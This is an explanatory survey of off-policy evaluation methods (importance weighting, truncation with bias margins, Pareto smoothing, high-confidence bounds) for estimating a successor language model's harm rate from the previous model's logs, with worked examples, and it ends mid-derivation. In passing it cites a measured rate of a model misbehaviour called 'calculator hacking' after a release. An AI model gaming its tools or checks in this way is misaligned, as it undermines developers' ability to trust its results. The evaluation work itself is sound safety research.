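# Estimating a new AI model's behaviour from the previous model's logs with truncated and Pareto-smoothed importance weights

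## The estimation problem and why a few weights dominate it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision-making system would perform, using records of another system's decisions. Much of the research concerns recommendation and advertising. For example, a company may have logs from its current recommender and want to know how a new one would perform. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) point out in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that testing a new recommender on live users is costly, exposes them to an untested system and does not scale to many alternatives.

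Before replacing the language model in service (the old model) with a trained successor (the candidate), a developer wants to know how often the candidate would produce some outcome, such as a harmful reply. Collecting new outcomes can be expensive, especially when people supply them. For that reason, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, ask whether human judgements of one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model.

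Each record in the developer's log has four parts:

- the context, meaning everything the model sees before it responds: the system prompt, the conversation so far and the latest user message
- the response
- the probability that the old model gave to that response
- the outcome, for instance a harm label of 0 or 1, or a user rating.

The developer wants the average outcome the candidate would get on the same contexts. The log's average doesn't give this, because the old model chose the responses. If the candidate gives some harmful kind of reply a hundred times as often as the old model did, the log's average will barely reflect it. The developer also can't look up what a different response would have led to, because the log has an outcome only for the response the old model gave.

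### The weighting identity and its assumptions

Importance weighting corrects for the difference by counting each logged response more or less according to how likely the candidate is to give it. Write $x$ for the context, $a$ for the response and $y$ for the outcome. The importance weight is the candidate's probability of the response divided by the old model's:

$$w(x,a) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}$$

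A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a whole response is a product of one ratio per token. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the same product for any sequence of actions. Small differences compound, so if the candidate assigns each of 200 tokens 1.02 times the probability the old model did, the weight is about 52. The developer can get the candidate's probabilities without generating new text, by feeding it the logged context and response and reading off the probability it assigns to each token in turn. This procedure is known as teacher forcing.

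If $r(x,a)$ is the average outcome of response $a$ in context $x$, the method rests on one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,y] = \sum_a p_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a) = \sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)\,r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y]$$

The old model's probability cancels, so the average of weight times outcome under the old model equals the average outcome under the candidate. Averaging over contexts then gives the overall rate.

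The line holds only if the probabilities are the ones that actually governed the logged responses, given everything that influenced both response and outcome. In *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, Wang describes working systems that break this condition because nobody stored the probabilities, or because a human operator overruled the system and the log didn't record it.

It also needs overlap, meaning that the old model could have produced the responses the candidate would give. A response with zero probability under the old model never enters the log, so weighting cannot account for it. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) notes that the plain weighted average needs overlap only where the outcome is not zero, which for a harm label means only on harmful responses. If the developer instead divides by the sum of the weights, the estimate needs overlap on every response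 the candidate might give, including harmless ones.

Finally, the log must have the same mix of contexts as the candidate will meet. Users change what they ask, partly in reaction to the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of this change in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by comparing GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour on contexts from its own traffic with its rates on contexts from the earlier GPT-5.2. If this had been the only source of error, their largest misprediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size is tolerable for spotting a tenfold rise in some harm, but too large for judging a rate close to the most the developer would accept.

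### Two estimates and how to judge them

With $n$ records, the raw estimate is the average of weight times outcome. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i y_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{sn}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An estimate's bias is the difference between its average over many logs and the true value. Its variance measures how much it scatters from one log to the next, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The mean squared error accounts for both bias and variance, and equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

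The raw estimate has no bias when the assumptions hold, but it can take impossible values. If the only harmful record in a log of 50 has a weight of 100, the estimated harm rate is 200%. The self-normalised estimate always stays between the smallest and largest outcomes in the log. It is biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) note in the preprint of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran thousands of experiments for their *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and found that the self-normalised estimate was generally more accurate than the raw one for the same amount of data.

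Unequal weights waste data, and the effective sample size puts a number on the waste:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Owen's derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers and assumes that each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/m$, the variance of a plain average of $m$ outcomes, and solving for $m$ gives the formula. The result ranges from 1, when a single record has all the weight, to $n$, when all weights are equal. Owen qualifies the assumption of fixed weights, because weights and outcomes both depend on the response. The formula can therefore mislead when the heavily weighted responses are also the ones with unusual outcomes.

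The effective sample size is also a quick test of the computed probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried it in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a study of language-model evaluation on 4,961 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. One of their candidates was a clone of the model that produced the logs, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have equalled the size of the full log, but it was only 26% of that. The models were identical, so the shortfall must have come from the computed probabilities.

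### A worked example

Suppose a log has 10,000 records, and the old model and the candidate each give only three kinds of response, A, B and C. Only C is harmful.

| Response | Old model's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Expected number in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 9,000 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.19 | 1.90 | 999 |
| C (harmful) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

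The old model does harm once in 10,000 responses and the candidate once in 100, so the true rate to be estimated is 1%. Every assumption holds exactly: the probabilities are right, the old model can produce every response the candidate can, and the contexts do not change.

Each C in the log adds 100/10,000, or one percentage point, to the raw estimate, so the estimate in percentage points equals the number of Cs. C turns up once on average, which makes the raw estimate correct on average, but the count varies a good deal. The effective sample sizes in this table assume a typical split between A and B.

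| Number of C in the log | Share of such logs | Raw estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% | 0% | about 9,140 |
| 1 | 37% | 1% | 1.00% | about 4,830 |
| 2 | 18% | 2% | 1.98% | about 3,320 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3% or more | 2.94% or more | about 2,550 or less |

The standard deviation of the raw estimate is one percentage point, as large as the rate itself. In 37% of cases the developer sees no harmful response and gets an estimate of zero. Self-normalising lowers the standard deviation only to 0.98 percentage points and adds a downward bias of about a hundredth of a point.

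The effective sample size is highest in logs that contain no C, because the sum then excludes the weight of 100. Even the middle figure of 4,830 overstates how precisely the log estimates the harm rate. Drawing 99 responses directly from the candidate would give an estimate as precise as the one from these 10,000 weighted records. Owen's asterisk applies here because the only response with a huge weight is also the only one with a different outcome.

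Mean squared error can also be misleading. In squared percentage points, it is 1.00 for the raw estimate, 0.96 for the self-normalised estimate and 0.98 for the unweighted harm rate in the log, even though the unweighted rate ignores the candidate and is a hundred times too low. That rate is near 0.01% almost every time, so it has almost no variance, and the square of its 0.99-point bias is slightly less than the raw estimate's variance.

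More logs help, but slowly. In this example, the standard deviation as a fraction of the true rate is one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful records. Reducing it to a tenth of the true rate requires 100 expected harmful records, or a million logs. Real harm rates can be much lower than 1%. Williams and colleagues report that after the release of GPT-5.4, a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns.

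The same concentration appears in actual calculations. Owen describes estimating the chance that a ten-task software project overruns 70 days by simulating slower tasks and reweighting the results to correct for the slower tasks. A first attempt with 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one project held 43% of the total weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) compares language models' treatment choices with the records of 500 patients. For the base language model, the effective sample size was 2.1 and one patient held 63% of the weight, even with the ratio at each treatment step capped at 20.

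Because the weights average one, if a few are very large, the rest must be small. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logs, reports a simulation in which, under weak overlap, nearly all the weights were close to zero and the estimators that relied on them did poorly.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

The example has one large weight. Real logs have large weights of many sizes, and it matters how quickly they become rarer as their size increases. A distribution has a heavy right tail when very large values are rare but still common enough to keep averages from stabilising.

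A result from extreme-value theory makes this measurable. Under widely satisfied conditions, the weights above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of them that exceeds a value $t$ is then

$$\left(1 + k\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$, the tail index, says how heavy the tail is. For positive $k$ and large $t$ the share falls roughly like $t^{-1/k}$. At $k = 1/2$, doubling $t$ cuts the share to a quarter. At $k = 1$ it cuts it only to a half.

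The index $k$ determines which moments of the weights exist, where the $m$-th moment is the average of the weight raised to the power $m$. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states that the $m$-th moment exists if $k < 1/m$. At the boundary $k = 1/2$, weights twice as large are a quarter as common, but their squares are four times as large. Each doubling of the weight therefore adds the same amount to the average squared weight, so the sum never stops growing and the variance is infinite. At $k = 1$, the mean is infinite for the same reason.

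The value of $k$ determines how much the developer would gain from more data. The journal version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives the rates. When $k$ is below 1/2, the error of a plain weighted average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. When $k$ is between 1/2 and 1, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{k-1}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many records at $k = 0.75$ and about 1,000 times as many at $k = 0.9$. When $k$ is 1 or more, there is no mean for the average to converge to.

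Even simple distributions can produce weights with infinite variance. One of the preprint's test cases has an exponential target with rate 1 and draws from an exponential distribution with a higher rate. If that rate is 3, $k$ is 2/3 and the variance is infinite. In the 2017 revision of the preprint, the average of such weights still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

A language model's importance weights never have infinite variance. Vocabulary and response length are finite, so there are finitely many possible responses, and with full overlap the weights have an upper bound. Their mean is also at most one. But Vehtari and colleagues warn that the bound can be so high that the estimate behaves in practice as if the variance were infinite. The worked example shows this with a bound of only 100. Vehtari and colleagues suggest reading an estimated tail index, $\hat k$, as a description of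 the sample, meaning that the weights in this log look like a sample of the same size from a distribution with that index. So $\hat k$ can be 1 or more even though the true weights have a finite mean.

### Four ways to respond

Wang and colleagues proved that when contexts rarely repeat and only the range and noise of the outcomes are known, no estimator can beat the raw estimate's worst-case mean squared error by more than a constant factor. Any substantial improvement has to accept some bias or use information from outside the log, and researchers disagree about which to do.

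Some researchers truncate the weights, replacing every weight above a threshold with the threshold, and add an explicit margin to the estimate for the resulting bias. Others use Pareto smoothing, which replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to them, and rely on $\hat k$ to tell when the result is unreliable. A third group adds an outcome model, which predicts the outcome from the context and response, so that the weights are needed only to correct the model's errors. A fourth approach is replay, in which the candidate model generates new responses to the logged contexts and those responses are graded. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses replay.

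## Truncating large weights and carrying the bias as a margin

With a truncation threshold of $\tau$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat V_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(w_i,\tau)\,y_i$$

In the worked example, the harmful response C has a weight of 100. With a threshold of 10, each C in the log adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated harm rate instead of 1. The estimate's standard deviation falls from 1 percentage point to 0.1, but its average also falls, from the true rate of 1% to 0.1%.

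Supporters of truncation accept this bias because they can state its direction and bound its size. The raw estimate is right on average, but the developer has only one log, and the raw estimate is zero in 37% of the logs in the example. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, defends truncation with the principle of "not trying to estimate that which cannot be estimated well". A log contains very little information about responses that the old model almost never gave. Truncation limits how far the few records of such responses can move the estimate, and the developer then adds a margin for what truncation leaves out.

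### The bias and its direction

Truncation doesn't change weights up to the threshold, so only responses with larger weights contribute to the bias. For one context,

$$\text{bias}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(\min(w,\tau)-w)\,y\big] = -\sum_{a:\,w(x,a)>\tau}\big(p_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)-\tau\,p_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\big)\,r(x,a)$$

The difference in brackets is positive whenever the weight exceeds $\tau$, so if outcomes are never negative, the truncated estimate is never too high on average. For a harm label, this means it understates harm. In the example, C contributes $(0.01 - 10 \times 0.0001) \times 1 = 0.009$, so the bias is −0.9 percentage points.

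This guarantee about direction applies to the raw estimate. For the self-normalised form, Ionides recommends capping the weights in both the numerator and the denominator. This shrinks the denominator too, so the estimate is too low only if the responses with capped weights have higher outcomes than average. They do in the example, where both forms give about 0.10%.

### How fast the threshold should grow

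An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the log grows. A fixed threshold generally prevents this, because the bias stays the same however many records there are. The threshold has to rise with $n$, but not too quickly. Because $\min(w,\tau)^2$ is never more than $\tau w$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\min(w,\tau)^2y^2\big] \le \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,y^2] = \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y^2]$$

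The variance of the truncated estimate is therefore at most $\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y^2]/n$. This variance goes to zero if $\tau$ grows more slowly than $n$, and the bias goes to zero if $\tau$ grows without limit. With full overlap, these two conditions make the estimate consistent even when the raw estimate has infinite variance.

To find the best rate of growth, Ionides assumes that the upper tail of the weights follows a power law. In terms of the tail index $k$, the density of large weights falls like $z^{-(1/k+1)}$, and the bias for a bounded outcome is of the order

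$$\int_\tau^\infty (z-\tau)\,z^{-(1/k+1)}\,dz \;\propto\; \tau^{-(1/k-1)}$$

Halving the bias requires a threshold 2 times as large at $k = 0.5$, 8 times as large at $k = 0.75$ and 512 times as large at $k = 0.9$. For $k$ above 1/2, the variance is of the order $\tau^{2-1/k}/n$. Setting this equal to the squared bias gives a threshold proportional to $n^k$ and a typical error proportional to $n^{k-1}$. A plain weighted average has the same typical error but an infinite mean squared error.

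Heavier tails thus call for a higher threshold, and so less truncation, which Ionides finds slightly strange. This is because the bias shrinks so slowly with a heavy tail that it becomes the main source of error.

A developer rarely knows $k$ in advance. Ionides recommends $\tau = \sqrt{n}$ as a general choice, because the estimate then keeps its usual rate of convergence when $k$ is below 1/2 and remains consistent when $k$ is higher. A threshold that grows more slowly can slow convergence, as $n^{1/4}$ does for any $k$ between 1/3 and 1/2. But at $k = 0.75$, halving the error takes 64 times as many records with $\sqrt{n}$ and only 16 times as many with the best threshold, which is much higher.

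Ionides also proves that with $\tau = \sqrt{n}$ and bounded outcomes, the estimate's distribution approaches a normal curve, even if the raw estimate has infinite variance. The developer can therefore calculate an ordinary confidence interval, but it is an interval for the average of the truncated estimate, not for the true rate. For $k$ above 1/2, the bias can exceed the interval's width.

### Choosing the threshold from the log

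Ionides offers a second method, which picks the threshold with the smallest estimated mean squared error, or risk. The difference between the truncated and raw estimates gives an estimate of the bias, $\hat b(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min(\tau-w_i,0)\,y_i$. Its square is too large on average, because noise in $\hat b$ adds to it, so the formula subtracts the estimated variance of $\hat b$:

$$\hat r(\tau) = \hat b(\tau)^2 - \widehat{\mathrm{var}}\big(\hat b(\tau)\big) + \widehat{\mathrm{var}}\big(\hat V_\tau\big)$$

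When the raw estimate has finite variance, $\hat r(\tau)$ equals the true risk on average. The developer computes $\hat r(\tau)$ for a range of thresholds and keeps the threshold that gives the lowest value.

Ionides tested both methods on a problem with a known answer. The target is a standard normal distribution, the draws come from a normal distribution with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma$, and the outcome is always 1. Here $k$ is $1-\sigma^2$, ignoring a slowly varying factor, and the raw estimate's variance becomes infinite once $\sigma$ falls to about 0.71. With 1,000 draws, the square-root rule's error stayed close to the lowest error possible with any fixed threshold.

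Ionides then set $\sigma$ to 0.75 and varied the number of draws from about 100 to 50,000. With enough draws, a threshold of $n^{1/4}$ gave poor results because of its bias, and $n^{3/4}$ reduced the variance too little. The square-root rule and the data-driven threshold performed about equally well, slightly worse than the best possible. The pattern was similar in a harder problem, calculating the likelihood of monthly case reports under a model of cholera.

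Every draw in the normal test has the same outcome. A rare harm is a less favourable case, because the outcome can depend entirely on the records with large weights. In the worked example, the square-root rule sets the threshold at $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, which leaves every weight unchanged. The data-driven rule lowers the raw estimate by exactly one percentage point whenever the log contains a C, so one C gives 0%, two give 1% and three give 2%. Its estimates average 0.37%, and it reduces the mean squared error only from 1.00 to 0.90 squared percentage points, whereas the best fixed threshold, 50, would reduce it to 0.50.

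Ionides acknowledges that truncation makes the most difference when the raw estimate is unreliable, which is also when the bias is hard to estimate. If the log has no C, the estimated bias is zero at every threshold.

### A margin from the missing mass

The developer can avoid estimating the bias by bounding it. Suppose every outcome lies between 0 and 1, as a harm label does, and write $V$ for the true rate and $V_\tau$ for the average of the truncated estimate. With full overlap,

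$$V - V_\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(w-\min(w,\tau))\,r\big]$$

The difference in weights is never negative, and $r$ is between 0 and 1. Replacing $r$ by 0 gives the smallest possible value of the right-hand side and replacing it by 1 gives the largest. Because the weights average one,

$$V_\tau \;\le\; V \;\le\; V_\tau + \big(1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\min(w,\tau)]\big)$$

The term added on the right, the missing mass, depends only on the weights, so the developer can calculate this margin without outcome labels. The inequality also holds when overlap fails, because the missing mass includes the candidate's probability of giving responses that the old model could never give. Those responses count towards the candidate's total probability of one but add nothing to the average weight.

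With a threshold of 10, the three responses in the example contribute 0.80, 0.19 and 0.001 to the average truncated weight. These sum to 0.991, so the missing mass is 0.9% and the interval runs from 0.1% to 1.0%. The true value is at the upper end because only harmful responses had their weights capped.

| Threshold | Average truncated estimate | Missing mass | Interval | Mean squared error of the estimate (squared percentage points) |
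|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.98% | 0.02% to 1.0% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% to 1.0% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 100 (no weight changes) | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.00 |

These figures are averages over many logs. In a single log, the developer uses the sample average of the truncated weights in place of their expected value and allows for sampling error. The interval is most useful in the 37% of logs that contain no C. In those logs the estimate is 0%, but the weights of A and B add up to only about 99% of the number of records, so the missing mass is still about 1%. The upper end of the interval has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and a one-sided 95% allowance for this raises that end to about 1.5%.

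The margin relies on accurate probabilities. If errors in the calculated probabilities make the average weight 1% too high, the missing mass is estimated about one percentage point too low, which would remove the margin in this example. Landesberg and Narayan's test with a cloned model, where the weights should all have been 1, suggests that developers can't assume the probabilities are accurate enough.

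The margin can also be too wide to help. Suppose the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, as they would if each of 200 tokens independently contributed a standard deviation of about 0.21. The missing mass at a threshold of 100 is then about 37%, so the developer could only narrow the harm rate to a range 37 percentage points wide. The developer can decide whether a rate is below 0.1% only if the missing mass is smaller than 0.1%.

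### The interval in use at Bing

The interval comes from work on advertising at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of changing the reserves, which control whether an advertisement appears prominently or in the sidebar. For five weeks they multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 for 95% of pages. They then reweighted the log of 22 million result pages, with exactly known probabilities, to estimate the number of prominent advertisements, the clicks and the revenue under other reserves.

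Their version sets weights at or above the threshold to zero, where Ionides and most later researchers cap them. Dropping removes more of the candidate's probability, so the interval is at least as wide. In the example it would run from 0% to 1.0%. For outcomes between 0 and 1, their full interval is

$$\hat V - \varepsilon \;\le\; V \;\le\; \hat V + (1-\hat W) + \xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat V$ is the estimate after dropping the large weights, and $\hat W$ is the average weight with the dropped ones counted as zero. The terms $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ allow for sampling error in $\hat V$ and $\hat W$.

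Bottou and colleagues report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. An outer interval shows the sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows. An inner interval shows the uncertainty from the missing mass. If the inner interval is wide, they advise changing how the data are collected rather than collecting more of the same. For a language model, this would mean making the old model's responses more varied or generating some responses from the candidate. A larger log allows a higher threshold, which recovers some of the missing mass, but it can't recover responses that the old model never gives.

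To check the estimates, the researchers ran a second set of pages of equal size with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results matched closely. This is good evidence that the method works when the change is well inside the range the log covers. Outside that range, the inner intervals widened sharply. The setting was also much easier than a language model's, because each weight depended on one random number instead of a product over hundreds of tokens.

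### Lower bounds with a stated confidence

Truncation can also give a guarantee at a chosen confidence level. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) wanted a lower bound on a new policy's average outcome that would hold with, for example, 95% probability. Standard bounds on an average depend on the largest value a record could take, which importance weights can make very large.

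Their solution caps each product of weight and outcome at a value $c$, giving $Y_i = \min(w_i y_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the average of $Y$ is also a lower bound on the true value. If $s^2$ is the sample variance of $Y$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

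The bias needs no separate margin here because it already makes the bound more conservative. A high $c$ increases the last term, while a low $c$ reduces the average. Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the proof requires that $c$ not depend on the records used to calculate the bound.

They first tested the method on mountain car, a standard control problem, using 100,000 recorded runs. The weighted outcomes averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316, although the theoretical maximum was about 2.5 billion. Their method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154 on the mean. An established bound that uses the sample variance but no cap gave −129,703, and another that uses only the observed values gave 0.055.

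In a second test, they built a simulator from a large company's website data and compared two ways of choosing advertisements. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per sequence of 20 decisions, and the new one about 0.086. After 2 million sequences, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million it rose to 0.0803.

The main objection to this approach is that it needs a lot of data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes these bounds as needing too much data for fields like robotics, where records are scarce. A company with millions of conversations has more data to work with, but the website test needed 2 million sequences to confirm an improvement of about 12%.

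A developer concerned about harm can apply the bound to the harmless responses, because a lower limit on their rate gives an upper limit on the harm rate. In the worked example, with $c = 2$ and a typical log of 10,000 records, the upper limit is about 2.0% at 95% confidence. This is twice the true rate but still informative, because all the harmless responses have weights below 2.

Such guarantees can also govern which policy a system proposes. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user set a minimum performance and a probability $\delta$. Their algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$.

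### Smoother ways to limit large weights

A hard cap gives the same value to a weight just above the threshold and one a thousand times larger. It also has a kink at the threshold, which complicates training a model to improve the estimated outcome. Several recent methods replace the cap with a smooth curve. The kink doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to evaluate a candidate, so the only reasons to use these methods are their accuracy and guarantees.

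**Logarithmic smoothing.** Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, use a logarithm to compress each product of weight and outcome. They work with negative costs, but for outcomes between 0 and 1 the estimate is equivalent to

$$\hat V_{\text{LS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1+\lambda\,w_i y_i), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

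As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\hat V_{\text{LS}}$ approaches the raw estimate. On average, $\hat V_{\text{LS}}$ is no higher than the true value, and its variance is at most $1/(\lambda n)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value is at least $\hat V_{\text{LS}} - \ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$. The paper also gives a slightly tighter bound.

Sakhi and colleagues compared bounds on a classification dataset they had converted into logged decisions. With 256 records, their bound was 36% away from the true value, and an earlier bound for truncated weights was 92% away. With 16,384 records, the gaps were 3.5% and 13.8%. Their bound was also the tightest overall across about 500 further combinations of datasets and policies.

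In another test, they used several methods to choose among four policies in 110 scenarios. Choosing by the raw or self-normalised estimate sometimes selected a policy worse than the one that produced the log, but choosing by their bound never did. In the 256-record comparison, the correct action earned a reward 80% of the time, so the result doesn't show how the bound performs when the outcome is rare.

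**Log-sum-exponential.** Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, transform the whole log together instead of one record at a time:

$$\hat V_{\text{LSE}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda w_i y_i}\Big), \qquad \lambda < 0$$

Because $\lambda$ is negative, the exponential term for a very large product is almost zero, so increasing the product further barely changes the estimate. The estimate is too low on average, but its variance is no higher than the raw estimate's if the weighted outcomes have finite variance. Even if their variance is infinite, the paper's bound on the loss from choosing a policy by this estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$, provided their moment of order $1+\epsilon$ is finite for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1.

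Behnamnia and colleagues first estimated the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution with $k = 2/3$ and a true mean of 1. With 10,000 draws, their estimator's mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.84 for a plain average. Its bias stayed at about 0.16 for every sample size because they fixed $\lambda$ at −0.1.

They then compared several estimators of an outcome with no upper limit, using 1,000 records at a time. In the heavier-tailed of two settings, the mean squared error was 0.67 for their method, 0.78 for logarithmic smoothing and 134 for truncated weights. This comparison has limited relevance to harm labels, which can't exceed 1. The weights in the test were moderate, and the extreme values came from the outcome, which truncating the weights doesn't limit.

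**Power-mean correction.** Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, pull each weight towards 1, the average weight. The general formula and the version they study most closely are

$$w_{\lambda,s} = \big((1-\lambda)w^s+\lambda\big)^{1/s}, \qquad w_{\lambda,-1} = \frac{w}{1-\lambda+\lambda w}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

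With $s = -1$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. If the old model and the candidate are identical, every weight stays at 1 and there is no bias. But the correction also raises weights below 1, so the bias can go in either direction. Truncation is attractive because the sign of its bias is known, and a developer who uses this correction loses that advantage.

The main guarantee concerns unlikely errors. Let $I_2$ be the average squared weight. For outcomes up to 1, the error of the raw estimate at confidence $1-\delta$ can grow like $\sqrt{I_2/(\delta n)}$. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, prove that with suitable settings the power-mean correction reduces it to at most

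$$\frac{7}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

At 99% confidence, $1/\delta$ is 100 but $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 4.6. This rate is provably the best possible in the worst case, up to a constant factor, and truncation achieves it with a suitable threshold.

The guarantee gives little information about a rare harm. In the worked example, $I_2$ is about 2.07, so at 95% confidence the formula allows an error of about 8 percentage points on a true rate of 1%. The allowed error depends on the largest possible outcome but not on how often that outcome occurs.

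Test results for the power-mean correction were mixed. In a problem with normal distributions and 1,000 records, Metelli and colleagues found an average error of 2.06 when they set $\lambda$ from the data, compared with 4.22 for truncation and 5.84 for the raw estimate. On a letter-recognition dataset with 20,000 records, the same correction had an error of 0.015, compared with 0.011 for both truncation and the raw estimate.

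The next table shows how much one harmful record adds to the sum under three of these methods, with a cap of 10 and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Original weight | Hard cap | Logarithmic smoothing | Power-mean correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 69 | 10.0 |

The log-sum-exponential estimate has no separate value for each record, but with $\lambda = -0.1$ each C adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated rate, the same as with a cap of 10. The true harm rate is 1%, but the estimates average about 0.24% for logarithmic smoothing and about 0.1% for the other methods. Moving $\lambda$ closer to zero would reduce this bias but increase the variance.

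### The objection that the threshold is arbitrary

Critics of truncation point out that the estimate depends on a threshold the developer chooses. In the example, raising the threshold from 10 to 50 raises the average estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Behnamnia and colleagues describe the choice as sensitive, and Thomas and colleagues call their own method for choosing it ad hoc. Bottou and colleagues set the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the log, which worked consistently in practice, but they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing the threshold before seeing the data.

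Supporters reply that theory narrows the choice. Sakhi and colleagues found that, for outcomes of 0 or 1, the transformation of the weights that minimises one of their bounds is a hard cap at $1/\lambda$. They set $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ in their experiments, which puts the cap at $\sqrt{n}$, the same threshold Ionides reached by balancing bias and variance.

For any threshold fixed in advance, the true rate lies between the average truncated estimate and that figure plus the missing mass. A poor threshold widens this interval or increases the sampling error, but the true rate still lies within the interval. In the example, the upper end is 1.0% for every threshold from 2 to 100, because only capped weights on harmless responses can raise it. Developers lose this protection if they try several thresholds and report the most favourable result, unless they choose the threshold on separate data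 or adjust for the number of attempts.

This defence doesn't cover a truncated estimate reported without its margin, because that estimate does depend on the chosen threshold. Vehtari and colleagues compared the errors of truncation and Pareto smoothing, and they prefer to let the shape of the tail determine how much to reduce the largest weights.

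## Smoothing the tail and trusting a reliability number

Vehtari and colleagues argue that a fixed truncation rule is often too severe and biases the estimate more than necessary. The square-root rule sets the same threshold for every log of a given size, although some logs have much heavier tails than others. Pareto smoothing instead fits a curve to the largest weights in the log and uses that curve to correct them. If the curve's tail index $\hat k$ is too high, the software warns the developer not to trust the estimate.

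The method comes from Bayesian statistics, where it is widely used. The R package loo, which relies on it, has more than three million downloads.

### Why the tail has a known shape

Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved in the 1970s that for most textbook distributions the excesses over a high threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution. The reason is easiest to see for a power law, which *Tail stabilization of importance sampling etimators* (2022) works through. Suppose that for large $t$ the share of weights above $t$ is $c\,t^{-1/k}$. Among the weights above a threshold $u$, the share that exceed it by more than $y$ is

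$$\frac{c\,(u+y)^{-1/k}}{c\,u^{-1/k}} = \left(1+\frac{y}{u}\right)^{-1/k}$$

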